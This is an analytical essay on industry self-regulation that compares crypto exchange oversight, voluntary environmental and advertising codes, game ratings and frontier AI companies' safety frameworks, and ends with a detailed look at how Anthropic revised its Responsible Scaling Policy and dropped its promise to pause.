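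Both penalties fell on a token's issuer. DAXA had no comparable penalty for an exchange that mishandled its customers' money, so the Virtual Asset User Protection Act addressed that problem when it took effect on July 19, 2024. The act requires exchanges to keep customers' cash with a bank, hold at least 80% of customers' tokens offline, carry insurance or reserves against theft, and report suspicious trading. It also made market manipulation and insider trading crimes punishable by prison. It left listing decisions to the exchanges, which adopted a common listing code that the financial regulator helped write.

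The law did not prevent a failure of basic controls. In February 2026 the exchange Bithumb meant to give customers small cash prizes but instead credited them with about 620,000 bitcoins, many times more than it held. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), the regulator inspected the exchanges and set out new requirements at a meeting in April, where DAXA and the five exchanges promised to strengthen their own rules.

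### American associations without a supervisor

The United States had no federal law written for crypto exchanges, and companies couldn't be sure which tokens counted as securities under the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. In 2018, Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the exchange Gemini, proposed the Virtual Commodity Association, which Bitcoin Magazine describes as a self-regulatory organization that would police the American industry. It resembled Japan's association in form, but Congress had given it no powers, no agency reviewed its decisions, and exchanges could decline to join.

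In 2019 Coinbase, Kraken and several other companies set up the Crypto Rating Council, which scored tokens from 1 (few or no features of a security) to 5 (many). It based the scores on questions drawn from the test that American courts use, such as whether buyers expect to profit from other people's work. This gave the companies a consistent way to judge a difficult legal question. The council was also willing to rate a widely traded token poorly, giving XRP a 4.

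A score of 4 did not require anyone to act. Coinbase announced that it would suspend trading in XRP only after the SEC sued the token's issuer in December 2020. The council also rated legal risk to the exchanges, not risk to their customers. Bitcoin scored 1, but that score would not protect a customer whose exchange lost or stole the bitcoin.

The threat of SEC enforcement was also unstable. The SEC sued Coinbase in 2023, alleging that it had listed tokens it knew had the features of securities, and dropped the case in 2025 after a change of president. A company deciding how carefully to follow a voluntary rating had to guess whether the SEC's future leadership would enforce the law.

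### FTX

FTX was one of the world's largest crypto exchanges when it collapsed in November 2022. It had some outside oversight. It was registered in the Bahamas, and accounting firms had given both its international and American businesses clean audit opinions for 2021. In October 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, published proposed standards for the industry.

He also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which used FTX. When an ordinary customer's losses grew too large, FTX's software closed the customer's positions automatically. A hidden setting exempted Alameda, so it could let its balance fall far below zero and withdraw other customers' money. FTX also advertised an insurance fund to cover trading losses. FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that the fund's published size was fictitious and that the software used a random number to calculate its daily changes.

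No auditor or industry body exposed this. The news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's weak finances on November 2, and the head of Binance, FTX's largest competitor, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's token. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with about $8 billion of their money missing. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

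Customers of two FTX subsidiaries did much better than those of the main exchange. FTX's Japanese subsidiary had to keep its customers' assets separate, and it let them withdraw again in February 2023. LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX owned, was under federal supervision and still had its customers' money. Most customers of the main exchange waited until 2025 for their first payments. The bankruptcy plan promised them more than the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022, but bitcoin's price had risen several-fold since then. The two subsidiaries were small, so Bankman-Fried may have had less reason to take money from them, but the comparison is unusually direct because they had the same owner as the exchange that failed.

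### What proof of reserves can't prove

After FTX failed, other exchanges tried to reassure customers with "proof of reserves" reports. In these reports, an exchange shows that it controls certain tokens, for example by signing a message with the secret keys to its wallets. In better versions, the exchange also adds up customers' balances and publishes a digital fingerprint of the full list, so each customer can check that the total includes their account. If the tokens cover the total, the exchange appears able to pay everyone.

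Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, warned in March 2023 that these reports don't provide "any meaningful assurance". The PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) lists what they can leave out:

- Debts. An exchange with $10 billion in tokens is insolvent if it owes $12 billion, and many reports don't check what it owes.
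- Borrowed assets. The exchange may have borrowed the tokens for the day of the check.
- Later use. The exchange can lend or spend the tokens the next day.
- Internal controls. A report doesn't show who can move the tokens or whether anyone would stop them.

The timing of a reserve check can make its result misleading. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, had an accounting firm check its dollar reserves on September 15, 2017. New York's attorney general later found that a sister company, the exchange Bitfinex, had moved about $382 million into Tether's account that day.

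The exchange's management can also choose the procedures for a proof-of-reserves check and decide whether to publish the results. Accounting firms became nervous about this work. The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies* reports that Mazars stopped serving all crypto clients in December 2022, weeks after Binance hired it. The SEC's chief accountant later advised firms to consider a "noisy withdrawal", or public resignation, if a client misdescribed these checks, according to Blockworks' *Crypto auditors risk suspension over misleading claims*.

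The warning is right about the method's limits but slightly understates its value. When FTX went bankrupt, its main exchange held only about 0.1% of the bitcoin that its customers thought they owned. Borrowing the rest for a day would have been difficult and conspicuous, so simply comparing the exchange's holdings with customers' balances might have exposed the fraud that FTX's conventional audits missed. The method is much less effective at detecting a 5% shortfall, and it can't replace a legal duty to leave customers' assets alone.

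### The laws in Europe and America

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) became law in 2023. The European Commission had proposed it in 2020, before FTX collapsed, partly in response to Facebook's 2019 plan to issue a global currency, Libra. MiCA's rules for stablecoins took effect in June 2024 and those for exchanges that December, although countries could give existing companies until July 1, 2026 to obtain a licence.

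Under MiCA, a licensed exchange must keep customers' assets separate from its own and is liable for tokens it loses through its own fault, up to their market value. It may not trade for its own profit on the platform it runs. MiCA also bans market manipulation, including wash trading. These rules address most of the conflicts of interest that arise when one company matches trades, holds assets and lists tokens, but a company may still do all three if it has permission for each service.

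Most of MiCA's rules came from ordinary financial law, but it adopted one industry custom, the "white paper". Bitcoin's inventor published one in 2008 to describe the system, and companies selling later tokens published their own, which ranged from careful technical documents to pure advertising. MiCA specifies what a white paper must contain and makes its publisher liable for misleading statements. For most tokens, regulators don't approve the white paper in advance.

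The American stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, took more from existing practice. Large issuers already promised to hold a dollar for every token and published accountants' reports on their reserves. Such promises were sometimes false. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, found that Tether held enough dollars on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018. President Trump signed the act on July 18, 2025, and it takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

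The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to back their tokens fully with cash, short-term government debt and similar assets. They must publish the reserve's contents every month, have a registered accounting firm examine the report, and have their chief executive and chief financial officer certify it. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Before the act, these reports were voluntary and carried no such penalty. The act doesn't regulate exchanges, so it wouldn't have stopped FTX from taking its customers' money.

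Congress has not passed a law for exchanges. The House approved the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act in July 2025. It would split supervision between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, giving the CFTC the larger share. Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, argued before the Senate vote that "whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated", as quoted in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

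Opponents also wanted crypto regulated, but they saw the bill as an attempt to enact rules that suited the industry. Unlike the utilities that asked for mandatory grid standards, crypto companies also wanted relief from an existing regulator, the SEC, so their support is weaker evidence that the new rules would be strict. Still, the bill would add some protections, including custody standards for customers' assets. Larger American exchanges already promised to keep those assets separate from their own, and the bill would make this a federal requirement.

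On September 15, 2026, a Senate motion to take up the CLARITY Act fell about ten votes short of the 60 it needed. The bill expires if it doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks it is unlikely to pass by then. House Democrats, who will be in the majority from January, are reportedly discussing a broader bill that would build on Representative Maxine Waters's proposed bill of rights for crypto investors.

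## Features that went with enforcement and with later law

The table compares fourteen regimes on the six features and gives both outcomes for each. Another reader could reasonably move several of the ratings up or down a step.

| Regime | Broad membership | Precise rules | Outside checks | Costly sanctions | Independent judge | Backstop | Enforced | Later law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
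| New York Stock Exchange, to 1934 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Copied in part, 1934 |
| Commodity exchanges, on corners | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | New rules, 1922 and 1936 |
| NASD, to 1996 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Under statute from the start |
| NERC, to 2007 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Copied, 2005 |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | None |
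| INPO | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | None |
| ASA (Britain) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, from 1988 | Yes | Kept, with legal backing |
| NAD (US) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cigarette advertising code | Partly | Yes | Partly | On paper | Yes | No | No | Stricter ban, 1971 |
| CARU's privacy guidelines | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Copied, 1998 |
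| German task force | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Copied and tightened, 2017 |
| EU hate speech code, to 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Copied in part, 2022 |
| Japan's crypto association | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Copied and tightened, 2020 |
| South Korea's DAXA | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Different rules, 2024 |

### Testing the features

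Of the six features, a backstop matches the enforcement column most closely. INPO, the ASA and NAD are the only regimes with a clear "yes" for enforcement, and all three had a public authority behind them. If backstops made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the five regimes with a full backstop would be about 3%. But with six features to compare, if each were as rare as a full backstop, at least one would match this well by chance about 15% of the time.

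A government backstop didn't guarantee enforcement either. The SEC oversaw the NASD while dealers kept their spreads wide, and Japan's regulator oversaw an association that was slow to write its rules. Backstops may work better when the regulator finds out about violations. INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of breaches, and NAD refers uncooperative advertisers to the FTC, but nobody in the NASD had much reason to tell the SEC about the spreads.

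The power to impose large penalties didn't lead to strict enforcement under the cigarette code, which allowed heavy fines, or at the old NYSE, which could take away a member's valuable seat. NAD can't fine anyone, yet most advertisers follow its recommendations. The chance of receiving a penalty mattered at least as much as its size, and that chance was often close to zero.

Precise rules and outside checks seem to work only when combined. None of the three regimes with vague rules enforced them, and five of the six without outside checks enforced nothing. Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005 but kept its vague targets, and researchers found no effect on emissions or accidents. Precise rules can also measure the wrong thing, such as the speed of a platform's review instead of the outcome.

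Broad coverage seems to explain little about enforcement. Of the nine regimes that covered most of their industry, only INPO and the ASA fully enforced their rules. A broad programme protects more of the industry's reputation, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to punish a fellow member.

The evidence for an independent judge is mixed. The cigarette companies hired an outsider, which had no effect, while NAD's appeal panels have an industry majority yet don't seem lenient. Independence probably matters most when offenders are numerous or powerful within the body that judges them, as Nasdaq's dealers were.

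Whether other members lose when one member breaks the rule is not on the list of features, but it may matter more than any of them. Exchanges dealt with defaults but tolerated market corners. Chemical companies in Responsible Care had fewer accidents, but their emissions were no lower. Advertisers report a rival's false claims but seldom report its beer advertisements for appealing to teenagers. Each contrast is within one industry, with much the same members and trade body, so differences between industries can't explain it. The idea comes from these cases, so they can't also count as a test of it.

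### Larger studies

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 to study American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Under an EPA policy, a company that looked for its own violations, reported them and fixed them could receive lower penalties. Short and Toffel examined which of the facilities that had committed to this kind of self-policing went on to comply better.

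Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which supports the view that self-regulation needs active regulators. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were less likely to keep it.

More surprisingly, facilities that made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to keep it than those that made it without one. Short and Toffel argue that threats can undermine a company's own sense of obligation. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten companies they already distrust, which would have done badly anyway. Observational data can't easily separate the two explanations.

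The finding may be consistent with the metal finishers' record, even though it is one in which plants that faced a stricter proposed rule cut their emissions more. A proposed rule threatens every plant, whether or not it has promised anything, so a threat may change conduct across an industry and still make each company's promise a poorer guide to what it will do. The facilities in Short and Toffel's study were also promising to obey an existing law, and companies may treat rules that go beyond the law differently.

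The largest comparison of voluntary schemes comes from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity that campaigns for laws to protect wildlife. The RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015) scored 161 schemes, about two-thirds of them environmental, on up to three measures:

- Achievement: whether the scheme met its targets.
- Ambition: whether the targets went beyond what companies would have done anyway and came close to solving the problem.
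- Uptake: how much of the industry took part.

Each measure matters because the shortfalls multiply. In the RSPB's example, a scheme aims to cut pollution by 20%, half the companies in the industry join, and 80% of those meet the target. The industry's pollution falls by only 8% if all the companies are the same size and the others do nothing.

The review counted achievement or uptake of 50% or less as low. It found that 64% of the schemes it could assess scored low on achievement, 78% on ambition and 57% on uptake. Overall, 82% scored low on at least one measure. Schemes that companies ran without government involvement averaged 0.16 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for those with some.

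The scoring is harsh in places. A scheme could score low on ambition if its targets were not enough to achieve the government's goal, and many statutes would fail that test too. The RSPB didn't score any statutes for comparison, so its conclusion that voluntary schemes are "rarely if ever an effective substitute" for regulation or taxes goes beyond its data. It also assessed ambition for only 30% of the schemes and all three measures for 16%, and it sometimes relied on the industry's own reports. It could seldom tell whether a scheme had caused the changes that followed it.

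In the RSPB's review, 66% of schemes that operated alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a threat of regulation, scored low on at least one measure, compared with 92% of the rest. The figure was almost the same whether the pressure came from existing regulation or incentives or from a threat. But "the rest" includes schemes for which the RSPB found no information about incentives, and poorly documented schemes may be worse in other ways. The RSPB treats this result as indicative only.

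Supporters of voluntary schemes could reply that these scores ignore cost. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash say the flexibility to choose cost-effective measures is what distinguishes voluntary programmes from conventional regulation. The RSPB found almost no evidence on whether such schemes are cheaper. Negotiating them can be expensive. The British government reportedly spent 17 person-years on 42 voluntary climate agreements.

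Newer reviews are narrower. The 2024 review that found weak enforcement covers only health-related codes, and Inaraja Vera covers government-run programmes.

### Film and game ratings

The American film industry introduced its age ratings in 1968. An R rating means children under 17 need a parent or adult guardian with them. The video game industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games. The board's M rating marks games suitable for people aged 17 and over. No federal law requires cinemas or shops to follow either system.

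From 2000 the FTC tested them by sending 13- to 16-year-olds, without a parent, to buy tickets and products meant for older customers. The share who succeeded comes from the FTC's 2003 survey and the FTC's 2012 survey, which also gives the 2010 results:

| Share of children who could buy | 2000 | 2003 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to an R-rated film | 46% | 36% | about 33% | 24% |
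| R-rated film on DVD | not tested | 81% | 38% | 30% |
| Music with a warning label | 85% | 83% | 64% | 47% |
| M-rated video game | 85% | 69% | 13% | 13% |

Game shops improved most, and they also faced the closest checks. By 2009 most of the game retailers in the survey belonged to an ESRB council that sent its own undercover shoppers to members twice a year, according to the FTC (2009). In the 2012 results, the retail chain Target refused all 37 attempts to buy M-rated games but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children who tried. Both ratings use the same age limit, so the difference probably came more from how the two products were handled and checked than from Target's general attitude to selling to minors.

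Game companies were also under more political pressure. In 2005 Senator Hillary Clinton and others proposed fining shops that sold M-rated games to minors, and a 2006 bill would have required the ESRB's raters to play the games instead of relying on material publishers submitted. Neither bill passed. Part of the measured improvement could be due to which shops the FTC visited. In the survey it published in 2006, children could buy M-rated games from 35% of national sellers and 63% of regional or local ones, so a later survey with fewer small shops would show better results.

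Even so, a fall from 85% to 13% is too large to dismiss, and it happened though no public authority could punish a shop for ignoring a rating. A backstop therefore isn't always necessary. The ratings had other advantages, though. The rule was simple, an outsider could test compliance cheaply, and the FTC published results for each large retailer by name. A shop also loses little by refusing to sell a game to a 14-year-old, especially if a parent comes back to buy it.

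The industry's good enforcement record is only part of the reason no statute replaced game ratings. California banned the sale and rental of violent games to minors in 2005, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck the ban down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011) as a violation of free speech. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion cited the ESRB system as a reason the law was hardly needed, so enforcement helped the industry in court. But the ban failed mainly because of the Constitution's protection of speech, which most industries can't rely on.

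The ruling also removed much of the threat of legislation. When the FTC repeated its test about a year later, game sales to children were still at 13%. A year is short, but shops evidently didn't abandon the system as soon as legislators lost the power to replace it.

### When people stop asking for a law

The forestalling model predicts that voluntary restraint will weaken demand for legislation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. The researchers asked people how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again.

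The programmes varied in two ways, as Malhotra (2019) explains. Companies might promise 30% or 70% recycled content in their plastic, and either half or all of the companies might take part. Even modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company joined. The researchers then ran simulations and recorded how often supporters of regulation came out on top:

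| Voluntary programme | Supporters of regulation dominate |
|---|---|
| None | 68% of cases |
| Weak promise, all companies | 16% |
| Strong promise, all companies | 4% |

A strong promise from only half the companies lowered the 68% support for a law only slightly, while a weaker promise from all of them lowered it far more. This suggests that people weren't simply adding up the benefits. If companies are the same size and those that don't join use no recycled plastic, a 70% promise from half the industry gives an average of 35% recycled content, while a 30% promise from all of it gives 30%. People may reasonably think a law is needed for companies that refuse to join, but Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". He suggests that outside auditors could matter more because the public pays less attention to what companies do than to how many take part.

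The historical cases fit the experiments less well. The EU hate speech code and DAXA each covered nearly all of their market, and laws followed anyway. People in an experiment learn about a programme from a short description and have no reason to doubt it. In practice, campaigners can publish evidence that companies are breaking their promises, and a crisis can change minds quickly.

The e-cigarette maker JUUL shows how self-regulation can partly forestall government regulation. It stopped selling sweet and fruity flavours in shops, which Malhotra interprets as an attempt to avoid a wider ban that would include mint and menthol. In early 2020 the Food and Drug Administration acted against most flavoured cartridges, including mint, but left menthol on sale.

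Enforcement and later law are related as the forestalling model predicts. None of the three fully enforced regimes gave way to a statute, while a new law followed nine of the other eleven. But the NRC, the FTC and, from 1988, British law already backed those three, which left legislators less to enact. That legal backing could explain both why the rules were followed and why Congress or Parliament saw no need to replace them.

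### What decides the timing and content of a law

Crises help to explain timing, but many crises produced no law. Congress acted after the 2003 blackout but not after those of 1965 and 1996. It still has not passed a law for crypto exchanges four years after FTX collapsed. Bhopal led Congress in 1986 to require companies to disclose their toxic emissions, a new duty that came before the American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care. Legislators can also act without a disaster. The FTC's survey of children's websites was enough to get COPPA passed within months, and Germany's government used test results similarly.

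These examples suggest that a trigger event gives legislators a reason to act, and that a credible measurement of failure can too. Either way, the timing also depends on ordinary politics. The grid bill had broad support and a finished text in 1999 but took another six years to become law.

Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* offers another reason for delay. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but makes everyone wait longer for a resolution. CARU's privacy guidelines came about a year before COPPA, whereas NERC's voluntary system lasted 37 years before Congress acted, but the cases differ in too many other ways to be a good test of the model.

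A ready-made text influences a law's content more than its timing. Legislators borrowed most readily where the industry had written something specific, such as the grid bill, the 24-hour limit for hate speech or the weekday limit on advertising in children's programmes. They often made the rule stricter, as Japan did with its limit on hot wallets. Responsible Care's promise of "ongoing reduction" was of little use to legislators because it contained no number to copy or tighten.

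Most private rules probably never become binding in this way. *Blurred Lines* (Green, 2016) studied private standards for carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions cut elsewhere. Governments often interacted with these standards, but the links were mostly weak because the standards served voluntary purposes and did not count towards legal compliance. Well-known cases of codification can therefore make it seem that governments adopt industry rules more often than they do.

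An existing private body mainly affects who enforces the law. Congress kept the stock exchanges and NERC and placed them under federal agencies, and Britain gave the ASA new work under Ofcom. Where no private body could enforce the law, as with social media, governments assigned the job to regulators. But having an existing body didn't make legislation come sooner, and legislators didn't always want to use one. The cigarette companies had a code and an administrator, but Congress simply banned their broadcast advertisements.

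Divisions among firms explain some of the requests for regulation. The Chicago Board of Trade turned to Illinois because it couldn't control the warehousemen, and utilities wanted binding rules because some of their neighbours cut corners. Division had less effect in Korea, where DAXA's members disagreed openly over WEMIX but the law that followed left listing decisions to the exchanges.

A crisis or a damaging test best explains when a law came, and an existing text best explains what it copied. Looking for a single cause of codification is therefore likely to mislead.

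### Selection bias

A new law followed nine of the fourteen regimes in the table, but that 64% is not a reliable estimate of how often industry codes lead to laws. Historians and economists study regimes that left good records, and scandals and new laws produce many of those records. A code that works quietly may attract little attention, and so may a useless code in an industry nobody is worried about. Nobody knows which kind is more common, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

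Including film ratings, game ratings, INPO, NAD and Responsible Care helps because no statute replaced them, but the sample still isn't random. The cases also influenced one another. NERC modeled its redesign on the bodies the SEC supervises, and the European Commission based its hate speech test partly on Germany's. The fourteen cases therefore provide less information than fourteen independent cases would.

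Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. Anyone who rates the regimes also knows how they ended, and may be tempted to call a sanction "costly" because companies obeyed. A few of the features overlap with enforcement by definition, since a regime without outside checks will seldom have a record of catching violators.

A small sample can disprove a general claim. Game ratings show that enforcement doesn't always need a backstop, and the cigarette code shows that an outside judge and large fines on paper aren't sufficient. The cases can also make a mechanism plausible, especially when one company or industry behaves differently under two sets of rules, as Target did with games and DVDs. They can't give the probability that a new code will work or become law, because estimating that would require a list of codes chosen before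 anyone knew their results. The RSPB came closer to such a list by searching for schemes with general terms such as "voluntary agreement", but it could score only those with enough published information.

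## Frontier AI companies' promises and conduct

Nobody yet knows how the leading AI companies' codes will turn out. Each of the large American developers has published a frontier AI safety framework, a policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. Many of them have also made joint promises to governments, first to the White House in 2023, then at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. A company writes its framework alone and can change it at any time. Companies that sign a joint promise all agree to the same text, but these texts are shorter and much vaguer than the frameworks.

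### How a framework works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months with broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) describes the basic idea as an "if-then" commitment, under which the company must adopt stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

In the usual example, biological weapons, the company first sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give someone with a basic science degree serious help in making such a weapon. It then tests whether a new model comes close. It starts with quick written questions and may follow with slower trials in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Testers have to get the model's best performance, for instance by letting it reason step by step or by keeping the best of many answers, because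 otherwise a dangerous model can look harmless.

A model that reaches the threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. The first prevents misuse, mainly through classifiers, which are AI programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. The second protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because a thief could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

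Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company's leaders make these decisions after an internal advisory group gives its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Under both policies, the people who make the final decision also answer for the company's revenue.

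### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House. They would test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities. They would also help people recognise AI-generated content, report on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the promises, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

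Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then available, so a company that stayed behind the leaders promised nothing about its own models. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

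Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. This is stronger than anything in the 2023 text, but each company sets its own thresholds. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one before the summit, so the commitments could have prompted at most nine. The text contained no penalty for the eight companies that didn't publish a framework.

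### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They looked for public evidence on each indicator from all 16 companies, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, took the top six places.

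The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the companies scored zero on all three.

These scores measure disclosure, because a company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence, although just one of the eight promises was about public reporting. A careful company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies, and some signatories largely don't develop models. The 17% therefore shows that the public couldn't tell whether companies had protected their weights, nearly a year and a half after the first ones promised to. It doesn't show that the weights were unprotected.

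The study also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' conduct. Forum members are mostly large companies with staff to write reports, and they might have published just as much if the White House had never asked.

Two later assessments covered a wider range of questions. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that promotes AI risk management, rated the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a threshold for pausing development.

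The same month, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. Both organisations want stricter rules, and their choice of criteria reflects that.

OpenAI scored 83% on one scale and no more than 35% on another because the scales measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of keeping its promises, which were modest. SaferAI assessed whether the company's framework would satisfy a risk manager in another hazardous industry. Neither could observe what happened inside the companies, and AI companies publish nothing comparable to the emissions data that economists used to test Responsible Care.

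### Eight versions of one policy

Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, so it offers an unusually good record of how a framework changes under pressure. By late May 2026 it had issued eight versions:

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Capability thresholds, safety levels and a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
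| 2.1 | March 2025 | New and more detailed thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower duty to protect weights from insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; roadmap, risk reports and outside review added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside review for the company's trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

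In the first version, Anthropic explicitly promised that if its ability to build more powerful models ran ahead of its ability to make them safe, it would stop scaling up its models or delay their release until the safeguards caught up.

After a year, Anthropic checked its compliance with its own policy. In its log, Anthropic (2026) admits to four lapses. It finished a round of tests three days late, and it replaced some tests without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin mentioned in the policy.

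Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it dealt with the missed deadline partly by doubling the time allowed between tests. The company argued that longer intervals would produce better tests, and it may well be right. An outside enforcer might have agreed, but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make the change.

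A more important test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time because it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for help with weapons. The company said it had developed more accurate classifiers for dangerous content because it needed to comply with its policy. This is decent evidence that the policy changed its conduct, since the safeguards cost money and no American law required them.

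Eight days before it released that model, however, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may more accurately reflect what a company can achieve. Even so, Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

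### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the earlier promise to pause. Much of the company's explanation is that its tests turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high.

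Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of dangerous models would pass a quick test, but so would 80% of harmless ones, and the company initially thinks its model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 50% to about 5%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 55%. The test was useful while models failed it, but once they all pass, the company learns almost nothing from it. The company could learn more from a long laboratory trial, but Anthropic reports that more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

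Anthropic also says that the safeguards it had in mind for later levels may be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites RAND, a research institute, which judged that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became that capable, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

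Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the competitive argument more bluntly in Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He said it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. This is the free-rider problem from the perspective of a company that might cooperate.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had seen a draft of the new policy. He told Time it was a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm because there was no fixed threshold.

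Both sides have a point. If the tests can't show whether a model has crossed a line, a promise to stop at that line is hard to keep or to check. But competition was foreseeable, since Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause mattered most when pausing would be expensive. Anthropic also removed the promise before any model had clearly triggered it, so nobody will learn whether the company would have kept its word.

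The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy obliged the company to stop under conditions that an outsider could name. That gave critics a much better basis than version 3.1, which clarified in April that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as every company is. The Seoul commitment not to develop a model with intolerable risks still formally exists, but it does little to replace that obligation because Anthropic decides which risks count as intolerable.

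### What replaced it

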